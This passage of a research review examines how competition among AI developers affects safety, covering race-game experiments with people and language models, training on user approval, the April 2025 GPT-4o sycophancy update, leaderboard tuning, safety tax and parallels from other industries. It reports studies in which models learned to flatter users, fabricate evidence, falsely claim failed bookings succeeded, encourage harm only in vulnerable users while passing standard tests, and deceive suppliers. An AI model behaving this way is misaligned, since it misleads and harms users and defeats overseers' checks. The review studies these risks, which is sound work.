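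The stakes were also small. Participants received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, plus £2 per 100 points. Someone who gambles a £2 prize for the fun of winning might be much more careful with a company, or just as careless if the company's money belonged to investors. Participants were 28 years old on average, and each decided alone within two minutes, whereas a board hears from lawyers, safety staff and shareholders. They also saw their rival's progress and accumulated risk after every round, which is far more than one developer knows about another's unreleased models.

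They could not talk, sign a pledge or pay for an inspection either. The experiment therefore provides evidence about competitive pressure but almost none about commitment problems. Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns as things to test next.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a group that included Domingos and Han had seven AI models play the game and compared them with 340 of the human players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model raced against copies of itself, and most of the seven were small, cheap versions. The middle column below gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds. The last column gives what best predicted a player's next choice after the first round.

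| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
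| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano comes within two points of the human average but barely responds to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 responds to its rival about as people do, yet plays Unsafe less than half as often. (The predictors are rough. For people, the statistical model behind the last column was right 54% of the time on a measure where guessing scores 50%.)

The larger difference between people and models is in how varied their play was. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's games and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into the same two patterns, both of which begin with a Safe round on each side, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A researcher who ran one of these models 340 times to simulate 340 companies would mostly get the same few patterns of play. Mixing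 several models would add variety, but there is no reason to expect the result to resemble the variety among people.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in essentially every decision at a maximum risk of 10% and in essentially none at 90%, and its average Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it almost never did so at 60%. At each level, this is better for the pair than doing the opposite. But Opus 5 played only against copies of itself. An always-Safe player loses the whole prize if its opponent makes a single early Unsafe move, and the comparison doesn't show whether Opus 5 would have noticed such a move and responded.

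Small changes to the instructions can also affect the results more than whatever a researcher wants to measure. Pham and colleagues told some models how cautious or fond of risk their company's executive was, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for risk, as shown in the gambles, had almost no relation to how they played. Simulating a "risk-loving executive" therefore mostly shows how a model follows an instruction, and researchers could get nearly any rate of Unsafe play by choosing the wording.

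A sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game through several different stories. The choice of story changed how Qwen played only when P meant Safe. Larger models may well do better, but the seven in the main comparison did not take the same test.

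The group also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. As the number of companies grew, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results don't clearly support the prediction that more rivals mean less safety, but they are a poor test of it because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, and the points also changed with the number of companies. When every company chooses Safe, each one earns 1 point a round in a race of two, 0 in a race of four and −0.2 in a race of five.

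These larger races show why it is hard to tell how falling behind affects a player's choices. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading, as the human study's title would suggest. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe in 50% of decisions when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably arises because players that rush end up in front, whether or not being in front affects their next choice. To test whether position itself affects choices, an experimenter would have to assign the lead at random, for instance by giving one company a head start.

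For now, language models are useful for finding flaws in a game's design before researchers pay people to play it, but they are poor substitutes for those people. If companies start to leave such decisions to language models, the models may be worth studying as players in their own right, though that would require races between different models.

### Role-play exercises

Role-play includes much that these experiments leave out, such as negotiation, several kinds of player and unexpected events, but it lacks most of the experiments' control. The best-documented exercise about an AI race is the board game Intelligence Rising. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Its creators also built an online version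 but find in-person games more instructive.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 simulation games over four years. It describes races as destabilising and reports that teams often reached international agreements that then came under strain. These findings agree with the formal models but add little independent support for them, because the evidence is largely what facilitators noticed and remembered, and Gruetzemacher helped to create the game. The rules also have to specify how dangerous a rushed system is. If they make disaster likely when teams neglect safety, those teams will often have disasters in the game, whether or not they would in reality.

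Games such as Intelligence Rising are better at revealing moves that a modeller overlooked. Cybersecurity was a recurring theme in that game, for example, but a player who can only choose Safe or Unsafe cannot steal a rival's work or protect its own.

More recent exercises have focused on governments. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises in which participants faced a national security crisis in meetings led by a simulated US National Security Advisor. For a later report in the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. These participants knew far more about policy than the online players, but their task was to advise a government in a crisis. Neither they nor people playing for £2 closely resemble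 a company board deciding whether to delay a model while a rival prepares its own.

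## How competing for users changes what models are trained to do

Competition can change a model through training decisions that, unlike a decision to delay a release, nobody thinks of as being about safety. A company wants its customers to come back, so it records which answers they like and trains the next version to give more of them. If customers sometimes like answers that flatter or mislead them, the model learns to flatter and mislead, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

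### How approval becomes a disposition

Developers first train a language model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, and then to imitate examples of good answers. Later, they score the model's own answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from paid raters, other AI models, or users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that developers are tempted to use feedback from users because it is free, satisfied users spend more time with the product, and the feedback helps a company fit its model to each person's tastes.

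Suppose a company's model writes product descriptions, and 2% of them contain a false but attractive detail. For each product the model writes two descriptions, customers pick the one they prefer, and the company trains the model to imitate the winners. If a description with a false detail beats an honest one 60% of the time, about 2.4% of the winners contain a false detail. The next round starts from 2.4%, and if the model imitates the winners exactly each time, the share reaches 11% after ten rounds, even though the company selected only for customer preference.

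### Winning over simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of almost exactly this procedure. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down its thoughts, and chose one of the messages.

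El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler method, a model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose and the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought. GPT-4o then compared the test messages with the original descriptions, biographies and articles, and counted the messages that contained false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback.

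| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content checked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
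| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

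The abstract makes the effect look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3% gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, and it amounts to about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. The abstract's election figures also combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

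The counts are so low that chance could account for much of the change. If each message is treated as an independent draw, the near-tripling of Qwen's social media disinformation is the only increase in the table that chance alone would not easily produce. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and education instead of biographies. The trained models again won more contests, and populism and misrepresentation again rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

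It is also unclear what caused the increases. The simulated audience chose between two drafts by the same model, so the models had no rival during training. A monopolist that wanted to please its audience would have got the same result. El and Zou also did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen drafts, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from further training of any kind.

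The gains in persuasion carry over to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). But they could not buy the watch case and find out what it was made of. A real customer could return it and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to train against false claims.

### A harder audience and longer training

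A year later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so anything the prosecutor added to it was a fabrication. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor was rewarded only for increasing the juror's stated probability of conviction.

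After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were far more persuasive. With a juror who started at 10%, Qwen3-4B raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication increased on two tasks outside the training too, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure on the juror to change its mind were among the most strongly associated, but so were logical arguments, so honest persuasion also worked. The reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest, so training could favour whichever kind the model found first.

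The models did not recognise some of their fabrications as false, so these were not lies in the ordinary sense. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, models from later in training were worse at recognising the same inventions, and worse still when asked in the role of prosecutor. This makes the problem harder to fix, since a model can't be trained to admit a fabrication it no longer detects. Training the models to spot fabrications also did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest tactics. This combination enabled the small models to balance persuasion and honesty about as well as the commercial models GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

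Training for a business outcome does not always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that the rate of deception changed by only 2 percentage points after 50 steps of similar training, too little to distinguish from chance. That training was half as long as in the Old Bailey experiment. The different results suggest that the amount of training and the ease of getting away with a lie both matter, but nobody has varied both in one experiment.

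### Finding the users who reward bad advice

A model can learn to treat different audiences differently. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in several situations. In one, a user asked the assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted to use drugs or commit violence asked for support, and the assistant learned to encourage them to do so. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had started with ordinary safety training.

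At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the counselling task with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise those users from background information about them. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave the other 98% sensible advice.

A developer would have trouble noticing this harm. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of all the training data, but this improved test scores more than it reduced the harm. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the flight example, this stopped the lies about completed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead,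 for instance by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the ratings were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they concede that one of their settings, in which users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the assistant more highly, is unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes this matter less, because a few users with bad judgment are enough to produce the harmful behavior. Real conversations provide some support for this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations in which an AI might distort a person's beliefs or take over their decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

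### Whether people prefer to be flattered

If people like flattery, any company that trains models on their approval has a reason to supply it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o, which sided with half of them. Compared with the other half, these people trusted the model more, rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise.

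The comparison overstates how much people like flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would sell such a chatbot. The study had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

Later studies used more realistic alternatives, and their results look contradictory at first.

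| Study | What people compared or tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that approved of them or one that disapproved | Higher ratings for approval |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary AI, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to flatter | Lower ratings for accuracy, no clear gain from added flattery |
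| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary AI or a more sycophantic version | Lower ratings for the more sycophantic version |

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three AIs, one of them sycophantic, and then chose one to continue with. People who chose the sycophantic AI mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

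In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that were given different instructions. They first repeatedly challenged each version's correct answers. Under this pressure, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering one 9%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its comments on their emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The two flattering versions were rated no better than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference.

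Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for what a person was inclined to do than against it. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. They had some reason to answer that last question truthfully, because their answer could determine which chatbot they got later, but the difference in willingness was only marginally significant.

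These results fit together if approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's ordinary models and then levels off or falls. A company would then gain little by making its model much more flattering and might lose users to a rival by making it much more willing to disagree, so competition would keep sycophancy about where it is. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence for this when they sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, and the average level was close to that of their own ordinary chatbot. People may also prefer different levels for different subjects, since someone describing a quarrel with a friend probably wants more support than someone choosing investments.

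Sycophancy may not originate in training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks it through every saved stage of models whose developers published the whole training process. Most of it appeared while the models were learning to predict text and imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Earlier evidence conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study that found sycophancy in models before preference training, and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage.

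Preference training can still strengthen existing sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures how much more reward agreeable answers receive than correct ones, and finds that this difference predicts whether a model becomes more sycophantic with further training. We can also learn little from published training processes about companies that train on clicks from hundreds of millions of users. Wherever sycophancy begins, a developer has to decide whether to remove it, knowing that users may not appreciate the change.

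### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which this went wrong in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI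 tested it alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated tests gave mostly good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test that could have shown whether the update was sycophantic, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

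OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of a few testers. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Staff spent two days watching how people used the new version, changed its standing instructions on the Sunday night, and started restoring the previous version on the Monday, a process that took about a day.

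The company then changed its process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and user tests looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mainly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates. (In September 2026 it shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests.)

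The episode is good evidence that user approval can shape a model in ways its developer did not intend, and that a developer may trust approval over its own experts. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, because neither account mentions a competitor or a deadline, and a company without competitors would also want happy users. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

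### Tuning for a public leaderboard

Rivalry is easier to see on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A high rank brings a company attention and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately before release and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

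Testing many versions of a model and using only the best score raises a company's rank even if the model has not improved. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests only one version gets no such advantage, so each company has a reason to test as many as its rivals do.

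This kind of selection can also change the model that people use, because the winning version is the one whose manner voters liked most. Companies can also train on the votes and questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, even limited extra Arena data improved results on a test built from similar questions by up to 112%, which would raise a win rate of 20% to about 42%. The paper concludes that companies were fitting their models to the Arena instead of making them better in general.

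It did not measure whether the models became more flattering or less honest in the process. Some of what voters like is useful, such as clear answers to common questions. The leaderboard evidence shows that companies train for public approval when rank is at stake, and the experiments on flattery give reason to worry that such training may also reward flattery.

### When customers punish bad behaviour

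Competition can also push in the other direction. A company that uses an AI model to write software loses money when the model wrongly reports that it has fixed a fault, and the company can switch to another developer's model. Tsoy models this kind of pressure with travel agencies that compete to have fewer chatbot accidents. Competition can similarly discourage flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found people who had stopped trusting its opinion of their work because it praised everything. But only 1.29% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, and other people welcomed the support, some of them for their mental health.

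Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that flattery can attract users without doing them much harm. They compared people who talked to the ordinary chatbot with people who decided alone. The chatbot favoured what people were already inclined to do, but talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to move people's decisions further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts the chatbot mentions. But the decisions in this study had little to do with personal conflicts, where Cheng and colleagues found harm.

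As with the accidents in Tsoy's model, the effect of competition depends largely on who is hurt and whether they can tell. The software company suffers directly from a false report and eventually finds out. A person who wanted support during a quarrel may never learn that the advice was bad, and the friend who didn't get an apology is not the customer. When an AI sales agent lies, the developer's customer is the seller, who profits from the lie. A developer would then lose business by making its agent more honest, unless the law or the seller's reputation made lying unprofitable. Wei and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 5, which used dishonest tactics on suppliers to get lower prices in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which AI models run a vending machine business.

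There is little direct evidence that companies pay more for reliable models. Most of these studies asked people to rate a chatbot after a few minutes, and none followed customers as they moved between companies. A customer who enjoys flattery for ten minutes could tire of it after a month or come to depend on it.

### How much safety costs a model

The race models assume that safety slows a developer down or makes its product less capable. Researchers have tried to measure one part of this safety tax, the ability a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tax is the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score did not fall. A model that solved 70% of a set of problems before and 66% after has a safety tax of 4 percentage points.

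*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies going back to 2021 in which safety training made models less capable. It also describes work in which training a model to reason better badly damaged its existing safety. A developer racing to improve reasoning may therefore have to repeat safety training and risk losing some capability again.

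But the size of the tax depends on the method, and researchers keep finding methods that reduce it. The same review cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning do less damage. It also cites a method that leaves the parts of a model most important for reasoning unchanged. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, so that the training doesn't pull it towards another model's style, and reports a good balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 models and small versions of DeepSeek-R1. *SAVeR²* gives the model automatically checkable rewards for safe behaviour, trains it on examples of medium difficulty, and aims to preserve its other abilities. Open models of this kind are smaller than the ones frontier developers sell, and nobody outside those companies knows how large the tax is on their models.

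To judge whether a tax is large enough to start a race, we have to convert it into lost time or a lower chance of winning. Suppose the best models gain 2 points a month on the test above. A tax of 4 points then sets a developer back two months. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.08, so a two-month lag lowers a developer's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33% to 30%, and lowers its expected payoff by about 5%.

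A two-month lag may or may not be enough to create a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the shared cost developers expect. In the two-player example from Abraham and colleagues' model, with a shared cost of 1, a developer facing a careful rival gains by cutting safety only if staying careful would lower its chance of winning from 50% to below 37.5%. At Gan's odds, its chance falls that far only with a lag of almost seven months. If the developers think the shared cost is only 0.1, a lag of 20 days is enough. Combining the two models gives only a rough estimate because they make different assumptions, but it explains why a small tax doesn't guarantee safety, since developers who see little danger will race over a small advantage.

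A more truthful model also loses some approval, and better training methods may not remove that disadvantage. People who used Naveed and Fain's accurate version wrote emails as good as anyone else's, but still liked it less. These measurements also leave out the time taken by testing and delay, which is the main disadvantage of safety work in the race models. A training method that fully preserves a model's reasoning scores doesn't reduce that time.

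## Field studies of competition and safety in other industries

When an AI developer shortens its testing, outsiders can rarely tell what it would have done without rivals. In other industries, economists have found ways to compare similar work done under stronger and weaker competition, and to check its quality.

### Haste in a race for credit

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what a biologist would know before starting, such as which organism the protein comes from. They then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising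 ones (the 10th).

Promising proteins were about 60% more likely than less promising ones to end up in a race between teams. Biologists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The result barely changed after adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity, which might have made promising proteins harder to work on.

Structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map a wide variety of proteins, provide a better check. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to gain from being first. If difficulty alone explained the drop in quality on promising proteins, these groups' quality should have dropped as much as other laboratories' did, but it dropped much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of laboratory, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

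One result fits less well, which is that structures that ended up in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that biologists respond to the rivals they fear, and that whether a race took place is a poor measure of that fear. Their survey of 309 structural biologists supports this. Hill and Stein asked each biologist to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They planned only 3% fewer quality checks, although they may have been reluctant to admit they would skip some.

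*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. People may therefore rush even when the loser keeps most of the reward. If so, the race models' assumption of a very large prize is less essential.

The closest parallel is a developer preparing a major model that it expects rivals to match within weeks. If developers behave like these biologists, they will cut the most corners on their most important models, possibly even when no rival is close.

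### Customers who want a lenient judge

Customers sometimes want a company to be careless. In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions at a price fixed by law. The car's owner wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes are not the garage's customers. Owners are 11% less likely to return the next year if their car fails, so a garage that fails a car may also lose years of repair work.

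*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations, comparing cars of the same make and model and adjusting for age, mileage and area. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, about one in 100 cars that would have failed passes instead. The total effect of competition could be larger, because drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient station.

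Cleaner cars are unlikely to explain the higher pass rates. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults shortly before the test. The rules make this easier with cars built before 2001, and competition raised pass rates more for those cars. Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. These stations were not more lenient when they had more neighbours. But their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points with each neighbour, so they are not a perfect comparison group. Areas with many stations probably differ in other ways too.

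Competition made new garages more lenient than established ones. It had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. By analogy, the AI developers under most pressure to relax their models' refusals would be newcomers with few customers and developers whose customers can easily leave. But AI developers can also compete on price and capability, whereas New York's garages had little to offer except convenience and a passing result.

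Stricter standards don't necessarily remove the pressure. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Carmakers have also cheated, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among them to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen had installed devices that changed how a car behaved when it seemed to be undergoing a test. An AI developer facing a stricter test could make its model safer or just make it better at passing.

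Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and that company usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business for decades. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others to study this question.

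Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as "junk" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not become harder to predict in general.

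Becker and Milbourn think competition lowered the future profits from a good reputation, so rating agencies had less to lose by inflating a rating. This fits the economic models that Trout reviewed, and new rivals could weaken an AI developer's promises in the same way.

Researchers dispute whether competition caused the change in ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in ways nobody measured. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) tried to correct for this problem. The original study also covers only corporate bonds, so it is weak evidence about the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

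### When competition helps or does no harm

More competition does not always make raters more lenient. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began competing with A.M. Best, which had previously faced no competition. They also cite evidence that competition improves stock analysts' work. Investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and mistakes soon become visible because the predictions are short-term. By contrast, a company that pays for its own bond rating prefers a high one, and the rating may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong.

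The effect of competition may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Reputation can restrain companies too. Becker and Milbourn describe earlier research that found concern for reputation outweighed the temptation to please paying clients at the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. Their competitor Fitch was still small for much of that period. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best when there is some competition but not much.

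Competition for donated livers led transplant centres to exaggerate how sick their patients were. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2010 study of this practice by Jason Snyder, one of their co-authors. The centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily so that they would look sicker and move up the waiting list. Because competing centres did the same, the livers went to much the same patients as if every centre had been honest, and the net effect on patients' health was negligible.

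This would be reassuring about AI developers only where they compete by exaggerating. If every developer inflated its test scores by the same amount, customers could still pick the best model. If they all cut a month of safety testing, their ranking would also stay the same, but all their models would become more dangerous.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to correct these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants, half of which they randomly assigned to a reformed audit system.

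Under the ordinary system, a plant chose its auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than honest measurements usually cost. Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

The clearest sign of false reporting was a cluster of readings just under the legal limit. The table gives the share of readings for one air pollutant, particulate matter, that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

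| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the reform, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

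About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

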